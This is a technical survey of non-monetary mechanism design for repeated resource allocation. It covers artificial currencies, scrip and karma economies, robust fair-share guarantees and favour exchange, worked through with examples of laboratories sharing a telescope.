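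Miller (2005), in *The dynamic cost of ex post incentive compatibility in repeated games*, studies repeated games in which players must have no reason to lie even after learning everyone else's information. No planner enforces agreements, but the players can pay one another. In many of these games, including those where two players repeatedly allocate an item, total utility falls short of the first best by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero, however patient the players are.

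The charges no longer balance. With continuous values, the winner must give up future utility equal to the other's value, as in Vickrey's auction. The planner would like to return this amount to the two laboratories, but a laboratory's refund can depend only on the other's report, or it would create a new reason to lie. Suppose that values of 0.2 and 0.8 are both possible. If both laboratories report 0.2 one night and 0.8 on another, the charges add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. If their reports differ on both nights, with each reporting 0.8 once, the charges add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Each laboratory's refunds must add up to the same amount in both cases, because the other has reported 0.2 once and 0.8 once, so the refunds cannot match the charges in both.

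The total promised to the two laboratories must therefore vary with their reports. It can't exceed what the telescope can deliver, so it must sometimes fall below that, which wastes utility. Greater patience makes each loss smaller relative to the future but gives more weight to losses on later nights, and the two effects cancel out.

Miller finds that players who share an item do better by accepting some inefficient allocations. For example, they can report only a range that contains their value, which reduces the future utility they have to destroy. Balseiro and colleagues leave open whether a planner without money could still approach the first best under this kind of requirement. Miller's result gives some reason to doubt it, since players in that model fall short of the first best even though they can use money.

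## Artificial currencies

A planner can give each laboratory credits to spend on the telescope and let the laboratories decide how to trade tonight against later nights. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) describes the simplest version. Each agent starts with a budget and bids in every round. The highest bidder gets the item, and the planner deletes the credits that agent bid. The credits never become money, so the only drawback of winning with a high bid is having less to bid later. If A and B each have 10 credits and A wins tonight with a bid of 6, A has 4 left, and B can win a later night of its choice by bidding more than 4.

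### How credits differ from money and quotas

Credits buy only nights on the telescope, whereas a laboratory that saves money in a cash auction can spend it on something else, such as a new camera. Because credits are worthless after the last night, each laboratory will bid everything it has left on that night, even if it has little use for the telescope. The planner chooses the credit budgets, so a rich laboratory has no advantage over a poor one.

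Credits lose this last feature if agents can sell them. Canidio (2023), in *Auctions with Tokens*, studies tokens that people can save and trade outside the auction. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, object to tradable road permits because wealthy drivers can always buy more.

With only two possible values, credits work much like a quota. If a report of 3 costs one credit and a report of 1 is free, a budget of 50 credits allows 50 reports of 3. With more values, credits give agents more freedom than a quota does. Suppose nights can be worth 1, 3 or 5, and a quota requires one report of each over three nights. A laboratory whose nights are all worth 3 must misreport two of them. If the planner instead gives the laboratory 3 credits and charges 0, 1 and 2 credits for reports of 1, 3 and 5, the laboratory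 can report 3 every time.

### Converting a mechanism with money

*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) shows how to turn any one-shot mechanism with money into a repeated one with credits. An earlier paper, *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* (2016), did this for a single item with a repeated *all-pay* auction, in which agents spend the credits they bid whether or not they win.

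For the two laboratories, the planner can start from Vickrey's auction, in which the winner pays the other's bid. The planner works out what each report would cost on average if the other laboratory were honest, and makes that the report's fixed price in credits:

| Report | If the other reports 3 | If the other reports 1 | Price in credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wins half the time and pays 3 | Wins and pays 1 | 1.25 |
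| 1 | Loses | Wins half the time and pays 1 | 0.25 |

An honest laboratory makes each report half the time, so it spends an average of 0.75 credits a night. The planner therefore gives it 75 credits for 100 nights. As under a quota, the laboratory doesn't benefit from claiming 3 on a night worth 1, because doing so uses up a credit that it will need on a night worth 3.

The same reasoning works for any truthful mechanism with money. Let u be an honest agent's average utility per round and p its average payment. In the original mechanism, no other way of reporting can give the agent more than u − p per round after payments. Over T rounds, any plan with total expected utility U and total expected spending P therefore satisfies

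U − P ≤ T(u − p).

With a budget of Tp credits, P can't exceed Tp, so U can't exceed Tu. The agent can't gain by lying, even though it places no value on leftover credits.

Charging losers as well as winners makes each agent's spending depend only on its own reports. The planner can then calculate an agent's budget from that agent's values alone. If only winners paid, an agent's spending would also depend on how often it won and how much its rivals bid, so a rival could make it run out of currency sooner by bidding aggressively.

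An honest laboratory with more than 50 nights worth 3 will run out of credits early. The planner can add a margin to the budget but, as with a loosened quota, the laboratory can use it to lie. A margin of √(T ln T / 2) keeps each laboratory's chance of running out below 1/T:

| Nights | Basic budget | Margin | Approximate gain from lying, per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 215 | 0.011 |
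| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 2,628 | 0.0013 |

If both laboratories are honest, the chance that either runs out is at most 2/T. Even if the planner then lost the value of the whole run, 2.5T, the expected loss would total at most 5 units, however many nights there were. The welfare gap therefore shrinks at the rate 1/T and the gain from lying at the rate √((log T)/T), the two rates that Blanchard and Jaillet compared with their own.

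Gorokh and colleagues give two conversions, one that applies more widely and another that needs less computation and information. They also show that with two agents, the *price of anarchy* of one credit mechanism, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium, approaches its ideal level. In the long run, even the worst equilibrium of this mechanism is therefore close to the best possible outcome.

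The planner needs to know every agent's distribution of values to set the prices and budgets. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) criticises the method as complex and dependent on knowing these distributions exactly. An earlier version of Gorokh and colleagues' paper partly answers this by showing that samples from the distributions are enough, with about twice the computation of the original mechanism. But the samples can't come from the agents' reports, because agents would exaggerate to get larger budgets, just as they would to get looser quotas. Lin and colleagues add that the method guarantees an agent nothing if the others depart from equilibrium, a problem that later credit auctions address.

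### Scrip systems and why they crash

In a *scrip system*, agents earn credits by serving one another. The usual example is a babysitting co-op, in which a family spends one coupon on an evening's babysitting and earns one by sitting for another family.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, study agents that follow a *threshold strategy*, volunteering only when they hold fewer than some number of coupons. A family with few coupons volunteers because it might otherwise run out before it next wants to go out, while a family with many would wait so long to spend another that earning it isn't worth the effort.

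Suppose an evening out is worth 1 to a family and babysitting costs it 0.5. In any given week, the family has a 10% chance of wanting to go out, and δ is 0.99 per week. Waiting for the next evening out multiplies a coupon's value by

0.99 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91.

A coupon that the family will spend on its seventh evening out is therefore worth about 0.51 today, and one for its eighth is worth 0.46. A family that already holds seven coupons won't work for another. If the co-op gives every family seven coupons, nobody volunteers, so nobody can go out.

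Too few coupons also cause trouble, because families that have run out can't pay. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) shows that when agents use thresholds, the distribution of coupons settles into a steady pattern. For identical families that stop volunteering at seven coupons, the pattern gives these shares:

| Average coupons per family | Families with none |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
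| 3.5 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | None, but nobody volunteers |

Adding coupons therefore helps until the total reaches a critical amount, beyond which trade stops. When coupons are plentiful, few families volunteer, so work is easy to find and a family can wait until it has almost run out of coupons before taking any. If every family reasons this way, they all lower their thresholds, and trade can stop before the average reaches seven coupons per family.

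The crash depends on the price staying at one coupon. If prices could rise, a family that already has seven coupons might still babysit if offered three more. But *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* points out that with flexible prices, each agent needs a pricing scheme instead of a single threshold, and the planner can no longer improve the system by adjusting the number of coupons. If many agents can meet each request, competition keeps the price roughly fixed anyway.

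Generous members can cause a crash too. Suppose some families babysit for free and meet half of all requests. The others then need a coupon only half as often, and the same calculation shows that they stop working once they hold three, so four coupons per family would now be too many. *Hoarders* have the opposite effect, because they keep working however many coupons they hold and leave fewer in circulation. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), a later paper with the same main title, advises issuing less scrip when there are altruists and more when there are hoarders. It also finds that agents who create false identities generally do harm, though a moderate charge for joining can discourage this. Collusion tends to help. For instance, families that share their coupons are less likely to lack one when they need it.

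Kris Johnson, David Simchi-Levi and Peng Sun study a scrip system in which the member with the fewest coupons, rather than a volunteer, has to provide the service. If that member refuses, the others never serve them again. In the babysitting example, refusing saves a family 0.5 units now. If the family could otherwise expect to go out once and babysit once every ten weeks, being excluded would lose it about 5 units. Patient members therefore keep working even if the co-op has issued a lot of coupons. However, someone has to keep track of who refused, and a member can't offer more coupons for an evening that matters more.

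### Karma economies

In a *karma economy*, agents earn credits, called karma, by giving way to others. Elokda and colleagues consider a large population in which random pairs of agents want the same thing, like two self-driving cars meeting at a junction. Each agent bids some of its karma. The higher bidder goes first and gives karma to the other, so the total amount of karma stays the same.

Suppose half of all trips are urgent, and drivers bid 1 unit of karma on urgent trips and nothing on others. The winner pays its bid to the other driver, and a coin toss settles ties. Half the time, a driver on an urgent trip meets one who isn't in a hurry and pays 1 unit. Its gains and losses against other urgent drivers cancel out, so it loses half a unit on average. It gains the same amount on average on other trips, so its karma stays level over time. A driver who always bids 1 loses half a unit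 per meeting on average, so a stock of 10 units lasts about 20 meetings.

A driver in a large population can't follow what every other driver does. Elokda and colleagues therefore use a *stationary Nash equilibrium*, which consists of a bidding rule and a distribution of karma across the population. Given the distribution, no driver can gain by bidding differently, and if everyone follows the rule, the distribution stays the same. They prove that such an equilibrium exists. Their evidence for efficiency is numerical. In their calculations, similar agents who care enough about the future achieve an efficient and fair allocation.

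Karma is also a promise of future service, but no planner has to remember what the driver who gave way is owed. Later drivers will honour the promise because they want karma themselves. Unlike Gorokh and colleagues' method, karma doesn't require anyone to estimate in advance how much each driver will need to spend.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) uses a motorway with priority lanes as its main example. Drivers bid karma each day, the highest bidders use the lanes, and the system shares out the karma they spend among all drivers at the end of the day. One argument for karma is that people resist paying with money. William Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, at a peak rate of $9 instead of the planned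 $15.

The aim in this work is to maximise *long-run Nash welfare*, the product of the agents' average utilities. Doubling all of one driver's values would double the product for every allocation, so the same allocation would still be best. The planner therefore doesn't need to compare one driver's urgency with another's. Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, karma equilibria maximise this product.

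That doesn't make karma the best choice when the planner wants the largest total benefit and can compare people's needs. The planner must also decide what karma can be used for. If the same karma covered both road space and electricity, someone who rarely drove could use it to charge a battery at peak times. Separate currencies would give everyone an equal claim to the roads and to the grid, but people couldn't exchange one for the other.

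### Goods that several agents can share

The data from one night's observations may be useful to several laboratories at once. Economists call such data an *excludable public good* if the planner can deny access to particular agents. Onyeze and colleagues extend artificial currencies to such goods. Their planner can produce the good in only a limited number of rounds, and decides in each round whether to produce it and who gets access.

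Suppose three laboratories share a telescope that has enough power to run on 30 nights out of 100. The planner gives each laboratory 10 credits, and the laboratories that receive a night's data must together spend at least 1 credit for it. The 30 credits therefore limit the telescope to at most 30 nights.

Sharing creates a new reason to lie. Suppose a night is worth 1 credit to A and 1 to B, and the planner runs the telescope whenever the reports add up to at least 1, splitting the 1-credit cost in proportion to the reports. If both are honest, each pays 0.5. If A reports 0.1 instead, the telescope still runs and A pays only 0.09, *free-riding* on B.

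Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker designed a rule with monetary payments that prevents participants from gaining by understating their value. The planner divides the cost equally, excludes anyone who reports less than their share, and divides the cost again among those who remain. A laboratory that understates its value either pays the same share as it would have if it had reported truthfully or loses access.

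However, the rule can waste valuable nights. Suppose a night is worth 0.99, 0.49 and 0.33 credits to the three laboratories. The third won't pay a third of a credit, so the planner excludes it. The second won't pay a half, and the first won't then pay the full credit. The telescope stays idle, although the night is worth 1.81 credits and costs 1. With n laboratories, the loss on a night can approach Hₙ − 1, where

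Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

When the planner repeats this rule with credits, each laboratory must decide how many credits each night is worth. Onyeze and colleagues study a strategy in which each laboratory divides all its values by a constant, chosen so that its credits last until the end. They prove that this is approximately an equilibrium. If the others follow this strategy, the most a laboratory can gain per round by deviating shrinks to zero, even if it adapts its reports to everything that has happened.

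Onyeze and colleagues judge the outcome by the *core*, the set of allocations in which no group could make every member better off by pooling their shares of the nights. In this equilibrium, no group could give every member more than about Hₙ times its present utility, where Hₙ is 1.83 for three laboratories and 2.93 for ten. They show that their analysis can't give a lower factor for this rule. If laboratories could only scale their values, splitting the cost in proportion to reports would bring the outcome close to the core.

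The planner doesn't need to know how values are distributed, and several laboratories may want the same nights. But there can be other equilibria. If the other laboratories spend their credits too quickly, a laboratory may do best by doing the same, because later no one else will have credits left to share the cost.

### Equal budgets, unequal need and inflation

Equal budgets seem fair, but they don't generally maximise total utility. Suppose A's nights are worth 4 or 2 and B's are worth 3 or 1, with equal probability. To achieve the first best, Gorokh and colleagues' method would base the budgets on expected payments in Vickrey's auction. These average 1.25 a night for A and 0.5 for B, so A would get 125 credits for 100 nights and B would get 50. Alternatively, the planner could give each laboratory 50 credits, charge 1 credit to call a night a good one, and toss a coin when both or neither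 do so:

| Rule | A's average | B's average | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 125 credits for A, 50 for B | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 1.88 |
| 50 credits each | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.19 |

The efficient budgets leave B worse off than taking turns would, and choosing them requires assuming that A's and B's utilities are comparable. Equal budgets lose 0.25 of the total, but both laboratories do better than they would by taking turns, and neither can get more credits by convincing the planner that its work is more valuable.

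Equal budgets are harder to defend when one agent needs more than the others. A hospital that serves the sickest patients may have urgent cases every day and quickly run out of credits. Its bids can't prove that it needs more overall, because bids in credits, like trade-offs between two goods, show only relative values.

The planner can set unequal budgets using outside evidence, such as how many people each food bank serves. Elokda and colleagues (2022) suggest redistributing karma when agents differ. But agents who expect the planner to top up low balances have less reason to save. Giving every agent the same amount, regardless of their balance, reduces this problem but provides no extra help to agents with greater needs.

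Inflation matters less when agents bid than in a babysitting co-op with a fixed price. Csóka notes that multiplying every budget and every later bid by the same number changes neither who wins nor anyone's utility, so only each agent's share of the credits matters. If A and B each have 50 credits and the planner deletes the 10 that A spends on tonight, A is left with 40 out of 90, or 44%. B's position improves even though B hasn't received anything.

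Giving every agent the same number of new credits reduces the share of the total held by those who have saved the most. If A has saved 30 credits and B has 10, giving each another 20 reduces A's share from 75% to 62.5%. Doing this regularly makes saving less worthwhile, so agents will bid more on nights they don't especially need. The planner can avoid this by issuing new credits in proportion to what agents already hold, or by keeping the total fixed, as the karma economy does.

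## Guarantees that hold however the others behave

Most proofs that everyone does well in equilibrium assume that the planner knows the distribution of each laboratory's values and that the other laboratories play their best strategies. A laboratory deciding whether to join a credit scheme may want a stronger guarantee, because a rival might misjudge its own needs and overspend, or several rivals might agree to keep one laboratory off the telescope. Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas protect an honest agent from dishonest ones, but only if the planner sets them correctly. Researchers have therefore looked for strategies that protect an agent even when the planner knows nothing about anyone's values and all the other agents collude.

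### Fair shares and ideal utility

Each agent has a *fair share*, α, which is the fraction of rounds to which it is nominally entitled. The shares add up to 1 and might reflect how much each laboratory paid towards the telescope. An agent's *ideal utility* is the average utility per round it would get if it had no competition but could use the item in only a fraction α of rounds. It would then choose the rounds it values most. A strategy is *robust* with fraction λ if it secures at least λ times the agent's ideal utility, whatever the others do. (Most of the guarantees below also involve small losses that become negligible over many rounds.)

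Suppose ten laboratories have equal shares, and laboratory A's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tenth of nights that A values most are worth 0.95 on average, so its ideal utility is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 a night. A rota would give A a tenth of the nights regardless of their value. Its utility would then be 0.05 a night, or 53% of the ideal.

No mechanism can secure every agent its full ideal utility, because agents sometimes want the same round. Suppose each of n agents has a share of 1/n and values each round at 1 with probability 1/n and at 0 otherwise. Each agent's ideal utility is 1/n, so the ideal utilities add up to 1 a round. But in a fraction (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of rounds nobody wants the item, so the agents can get at most

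1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

between them. This is 0.75 for two agents and 0.651 for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as n grows. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, use this example to prove that no mechanism can guarantee every agent a larger fraction. Even a planner who could see all the values would face the same limit.

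### Securing half with a fixed bid

*The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) gives a strategy that secures an agent half of its ideal utility however the other agents behave. Agents start with credits in proportion to their fair shares, and the highest bidder pays its own bid in credits. Banerjee and colleagues later gave a simpler argument for the same fraction.

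Suppose ten laboratories with 100 credits each share the telescope for 1,000 nights. A bids a fixed amount whenever a night is among its best tenth, which happens about 100 times. Its rivals have 900 credits between them and must at least match A's bid on every night they want to keep from it:

| A's bid | Nights the rivals can block | A's best nights left unblocked | Wins A can afford | A's wins |
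|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 450 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 225 | 77.5 | 25 | 25 |

The rivals can't save their credits for the nights A wants, because A's values are private and independent from night to night. If A's share is small, a fixed bid of b secures the smaller of 1/b and 1 − 1/b, so b = 2 is best. A needs to know only how its own values are distributed to use this strategy.

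The plain auction works badly when a job takes several nights and the telescope can't interrupt it. On a night with little demand, a laboratory could reserve the next month for almost no credits and shut out everyone whose needs arose later. Banerjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimum bid of 2 credits per night for any reservation longer than one night, which again guarantees half.

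They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half when jobs can be long. Suppose many laboratories each occasionally need 100 nights in a row, and together they make one request every 100 nights on average. If each laboratory got its ideal utility, the telescope would be in almost constant use. But laboratories whose needs arise during a job miss out, and after each job the telescope stands idle for an average of 100 nights until the next request, so it is in use only half the time.

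### Priority for whoever has won least

*Dynamic max-min fairness* needs no credits. In each round, agents either ask for the item or pass, and the planner gives it to the agent asking that has won least often relative to its fair share. Fikioris and colleagues prove that an agent with fair share α secures 1/(2 − α) of its ideal utility by asking only in the fraction α of rounds when it values the item most. That is 67% for two agents with equal shares and 53% for ten.

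To see why, say that A is blocked on any night when it would lose if it asked, whether or not it asks. With two equal laboratories, A is blocked only when B has won less often and asks. So over the whole run, A wins at least about as many nights as it is blocked. Suppose A is blocked on a fraction x of nights. A asks on half of all nights and B can't predict which, so A wins (1 − x)/2 of all nights. This must be at least x, so x is at most 1/3, and A wins at least two-thirds of the nights it asks for.

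An agent can often do much better by asking more often. Suppose fifty laboratories share the telescope for 1,000 nights and A's values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A's fair share is its best 20 nights, worth an average of 0.99 each. If A instead asks on its best 200 nights, it is sure of about 18.5 wins, worth an average of 0.9 each. It secures about 84% of its ideal utility, compared with just over 50% if it asks on only 20 nights. Asking more often would gain A little if nights outside its best 20 were worthless to it. The ceiling of 0.632 comes from cases like this, so it may understate what agents with more varied values can achieve.

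The guarantee also holds after every round, with a loss that doesn't grow over time, so a planner can restart the count when a new laboratory joins. In the credit auctions, by contrast, the planner has to fix the number of rounds in advance.

Persistent values weaken the guarantee, because rivals can use A's past requests to predict when it will next want the telescope. Fikioris and colleagues measure persistence with a number γ, which is 1 for independent values and falls towards 0 as values become more persistent. If A asks less often than its share allows, it reveals less and can secure a fraction proportional to γ. In the worst case, A can't secure more than γ/(1 + γ) under this rule, which is about 9% if γ is 0.1.

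### Bidding at random

Rivals can block a fixed bid by barely exceeding it. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) has the agent choose each bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 credits equally likely, so that rivals have to spend more credits to block it. The agent still bids only on its best nights. This guarantees it 2 − √2, or about 0.59, of its ideal utility.

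If A's share is small, its rivals have about one credit to spend per night. Bidding one more credit raises their chance of beating A by 1/2.41, or 41 percentage points, so on average they can block at most 41% of A's bids. They also can't make A run out of credits too soon. If they bid 1 credit every night, A wins 59% of its bids and spends an average of 1.71 credits per win. That averages 1 credit per bid, which A's budget exactly covers.

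Rivals can still choose their bids freely, which limits this approach. Lin and colleagues prove that no strategy that ignores past rounds can secure more than 0.6 in this auction.

### Charging more when others ask

In November 2025, Lin and colleagues raised the guarantee to 5/8, or 0.625, with a mechanism based on *competitive subsidies*, in which agents no longer choose how much to bid. Over T rounds, an agent with share α gets αT credits. In each round, it can ask for the item or pass, and the planner chooses a winner at random from those who ask. If k agents ask, the winner pays

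(8/3) × k/(k + 1) credits.

| Agents asking, including A | A's chance of winning | Price if A wins | A's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 16/9 | 8/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 32/15 | 8/15 |

An agent that runs out of credits can't ask again. The price also equals the average highest bid if each asker drew a bid at random between 0 and 8/3.

A asks on the fraction α of nights it values most, so it has one credit for each request. It needs to win 5/8 of those nights. Suppose A's share is very small, so that the rivals have about one credit for every night and A's requests hardly affect how many credits they spend.

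If A has credits left at the end, how often it wins depends on how often its rivals had enough credits to compete. When j rivals ask and A passes, the winner pays (8/3) × j/(j + 1) credits. When A asks too, they lower its chance of winning from 1 to 1/(j + 1), a drop of j/(j + 1). Each credit the rivals spend therefore lowers A's chance on one night by 3/8, however many of them ask. With one credit a night, they can lower A's average chance by at most 3/8, so A wins at least 5/8 of the nights it asks for.

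If A runs out of credits, its wins depend on the average price it has paid. Suppose one rival asks on a fraction x of nights. Each time A asks, it spends an average of

(1 − x) × 4/3 + x × 8/9 = 4/3 − 4x/9 credits.

A can run out of credits only if this is at least 1, so x can't exceed 3/4. At x = 3/4, A is alone on two of every eight nights it asks for and faces a rival on the other six. It wins both of the uncontested nights for 4/3 credits each and three of the contested ones for 16/9 each, so its eight credits buy five wins. If the rival asks less often, A pays a lower average price and wins more. If two rivals ask together, A wins at least two-thirds of its nights before its credits run out.

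If 8/3 were replaced with a larger number, others would need more credits to block A, but A would also run out of credits sooner. With b in place of 8/3, an agent with credits left secures 1 − 1/b and one that runs out secures 5/(3b). The two are equal, at 5/8, when b is 8/3. Lin and colleagues searched numerically for other prices that depend on the number of askers, and found none that would let this strategy secure more than 5/8, which is already close to the ceiling of 0.632.

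### Making robust strategies an equilibrium

A strategy designed for hostile rivals may be too cautious against ordinary ones. If many laboratories use competitive subsidies and each asks only on its best fraction α of nights, they spend about 0.98 credits per request on average. Each ends with about 2% of its credits unspent and could gain by asking slightly more often.

With equal shares, Lin and colleagues fix this by raising prices by about 2%, replacing 8/3 with roughly e (2.72), so that the laboratories use up their credits. But a laboratory that rarely needs the telescope could then gain by asking less often, because its rivals would face less competition, win more often and run out of credits sooner. The planner therefore makes each laboratory ask on nearly its full share of nights. With these changes, the strategy is approximately an equilibrium in which each laboratory gets at least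 63% of its ideal utility, though the fraction it can secure against hostile rivals falls to about 61%.

Dynamic max-min fairness is harder to fix. *Allocating Public Goods via Dynamic Max-Min Fairness* shows that even with two agents, there may be no equilibrium in which each asks whenever its value exceeds a fixed threshold.

Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, instead limit each agent to roughly its fair share of requests and vary the odds when requests clash. Suppose A has a share of 0.2 and B has 0.8. If both ask, A wins with probability 0.8. A's chance of winning when it asks is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, and B's is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. In general, each agent gets at least

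1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

of its ideal utility in equilibrium. No mechanism can guarantee every agent more for a given set of shares.

With many agents, this mechanism guarantees A only half if its rivals collude. When everyone is honest, several rivals often ask on the same night, leaving other nights free for A. Colluding rivals can spread out their requests so that A nearly always faces exactly one of them.

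### How much an equilibrium can waste

A robust strategy limits how bad an equilibrium can be for an agent, even if nobody plays it. If an agent could secure 5/8 of its ideal utility but was getting less, it would switch to the robust strategy, so every equilibrium must give it at least 5/8. When all agents have equal shares and the same distribution of values, this also limits the loss in total utility. The first best then gives each agent 1/n of the rounds on average, so no agent gets more than its ideal utility from it. If the robust strategy secures a fraction λ of ideal utility, the first best is therefore at most 1/λ times the total utility in any equilibrium, or 1.6 times when λ is 5/8.

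For ten laboratories with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, every equilibrium yields at least 10 × 0.095 × 5/8 = 0.59 a night, compared with a first best of 0.91. The argument doesn't work for laboratories with different needs, because the first best might give one of them far more than its fair share.

In September 2026, Csóka found a bound that allows for different needs and doesn't require adding up utilities. It applies to the plain credit auction. Over a long run, no allocation rule could give every agent more than 1.283 times what it gets in equilibrium. (A different rule might still help one agent by much more than that, at the expense of others.)

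Csóka's strategy isn't subject to the 0.6 limit because it adjusts to what has happened so far. When A's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it bids approximately a fraction

v(1 + s)/m

of all the credits still in circulation, where v is tonight's value, s is A's current share of the credits and m is the number of nights left. Suppose 100 nights and 1,000 credits remain, and A has 200 of the credits. It bids 12 on a night worth 1 and 6 on a night worth 0.5. If a rival outbids it with 20 credits, A's share rises from 20% to 20.4%. Colluding rivals can do no better than a single rival with their combined credits, because whichever of them outbids A pays exactly its own bid.

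This strategy secures what Csóka calls the *fair floor*. An agent with a share of 1/n has a fair floor equal to what each copy would get if n copies of the agent shared the item and the copy with the highest value always won. With ten laboratories and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fair floor is 1/11 a night, or 96% of A's ideal utility. If A instead has a use for the telescope on one night in ten, the floor is 65% of its ideal utility, which equals the ceiling for ten agents. Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, point out that the fair floor, as a fraction of ideal utility, is never below the ceiling, so Csóka's strategy achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee.

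A simple argument gives a weaker bound of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Under any rule, at least one agent gets no more than its fair share of rounds. That agent's utility can't exceed its ideal utility, which is at most e/(e − 1) times its fair floor. Csóka's more detailed analysis lowers the bound to 1.283, and to 1.147 if the comparison includes only rules that keep every agent within its fair share.

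Csóka had previously secured the fair floor, with some losses, using the accounts that record how much each agent's reports harm the others. That method required agents to report their value distributions, whereas the auction requires only bids. The auction result still assumes that values are independent from night to night. Otherwise, rivals could learn from A's earlier bids when to compete.

### Jobs that can wait

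The ceiling of 0.632 assumes that a request loses its value if the planner doesn't meet it immediately. That assumption fits a telescope observing a brief event, but a computing job can often wait. If two laboratories have important jobs today and neither has a new one tomorrow, a cluster that handles one job a day can run one today and the other tomorrow.

In October 2026, Lin, Onyeze and colleagues studied laboratories with equal shares of such a cluster. Each laboratory receives one job per period, whose value only it knows, and every waiting job has a fixed chance of expiring before the next period. A fully informed planner could guarantee every laboratory some fraction of its ideal utility. The largest such fraction rises from the earlier ceiling towards 1 as the chance of expiry falls towards zero. Their mechanism guarantees each laboratory the same fraction even if the others collude,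 minus a total loss that grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods.

Each laboratory reports how many of its waiting jobs are important, meaning their values are in the top 1/n of its distribution. The planner chooses at random among the laboratories that report at least one. To discourage exaggeration, the planner keeps accounts like Csóka's, which here record how much one laboratory's reports reduce the number of important jobs another can expect to complete. A laboratory that owes another too much must report zero until its debt falls.

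Calculating these debts is difficult because a job that runs today can delay others for many periods. The planner estimates the effect by simulating two futures with the same random events, one starting from the laboratory's actual report and the other from a randomly drawn honest one. The planner can stop once the two simulated queues match, because the futures will be identical from then on. The planner doesn't need to know how much anyone values a job, since a new job is important with probability 1/n for every laboratory.

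Choosing a laboratory at random each period would be much simpler, but it could lose most of the benefit of letting jobs wait. With 200 laboratories and a 10% chance that a job expires each period, a job lasts 10 periods on average, and its owner has a 1 in 200 chance of being chosen in each. If each laboratory has a valuable job only once in 200 periods, at most 5% of those jobs get done. If jobs never expired, the laboratories could take turns, each saving its best jobs for its turn.

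## Exchanging favours without a planner who can commit

Alice and Bob work at the same hospital and can sometimes cover a shift for each other. No planner keeps accounts or enforces promises. In each round, there is a 1/4 chance that Alice is free to cover for Bob and a 1/4 chance that Bob is free to cover for Alice. Otherwise, neither is free. Covering a shift lowers the helper's utility by 1 and raises the other person's by 3. Only the person who is free knows it, so if Alice doesn't cover for Bob, he can't tell whether she was free.

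If they always helped, each would gain an average of 1/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 1 = 0.5 a round, which is the first best. But Alice could pretend that she was never free and still get Bob's favours. Bob therefore has to make his future help depend on what Alice has done for him, and both must be willing to keep to this arrangement at every stage, because nobody will enforce it.

### One favour at a time

In the simplest arrangement, whoever received the last favour owes the next one. If Bob owes a favour, he helps as soon as he is free, and then Alice owes one. Until Bob helps, Alice does nothing for him, even when she is free. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, call this a simple favour-exchange relationship. It works like a single chip that passes to whoever did the last favour.

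In each round, the person without the chip is free with probability 1/4. When that happens, the holder gains 3, the other person loses 1, and the chip changes hands. The holder's expected advantage over the other person is therefore 1/4 × (3 + 1) = 1 unit per round. Priority in the telescope example had the same value and changed hands equally often, so the total discounted advantage is again 2/(2 − δ).

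A favour costs 1 unit now and earns the chip from the next round. It is therefore worth doing if 2δ/(2 − δ) is at least 1, that is, if δ is at least 2/3. In general, if each person is free with probability p and a favour costs c and is worth b, the condition is

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p(b/c − 1)).

Less patient people can trade favours only if the recipient's benefit is large relative to the giver's loss. Kalla (2010), in *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions*, shows that risk-averse people can always meet this condition by keeping their favours small. Suppose that one person has an income of 1, the other has nothing, and each person's utility is the square root of their income. Giving away 0.01 lowers the giver's utility by about 0.005 and raises the recipient's by 0.1. With this ratio of 20 to 1 and p = 1/4, a discount factor δ of about 0.17 is enough.

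The single chip wastes half of all opportunities because its holder never helps, so Alice and Bob together gain 0.5 a round instead of 1. The telescope's priority rule wasted nothing because it rewarded laboratories by letting them win ties. Alice and Bob have no ties, so Bob can reward Alice for a past favour only by excusing her from the next one, which saves her 1 unit but deprives him of 3.

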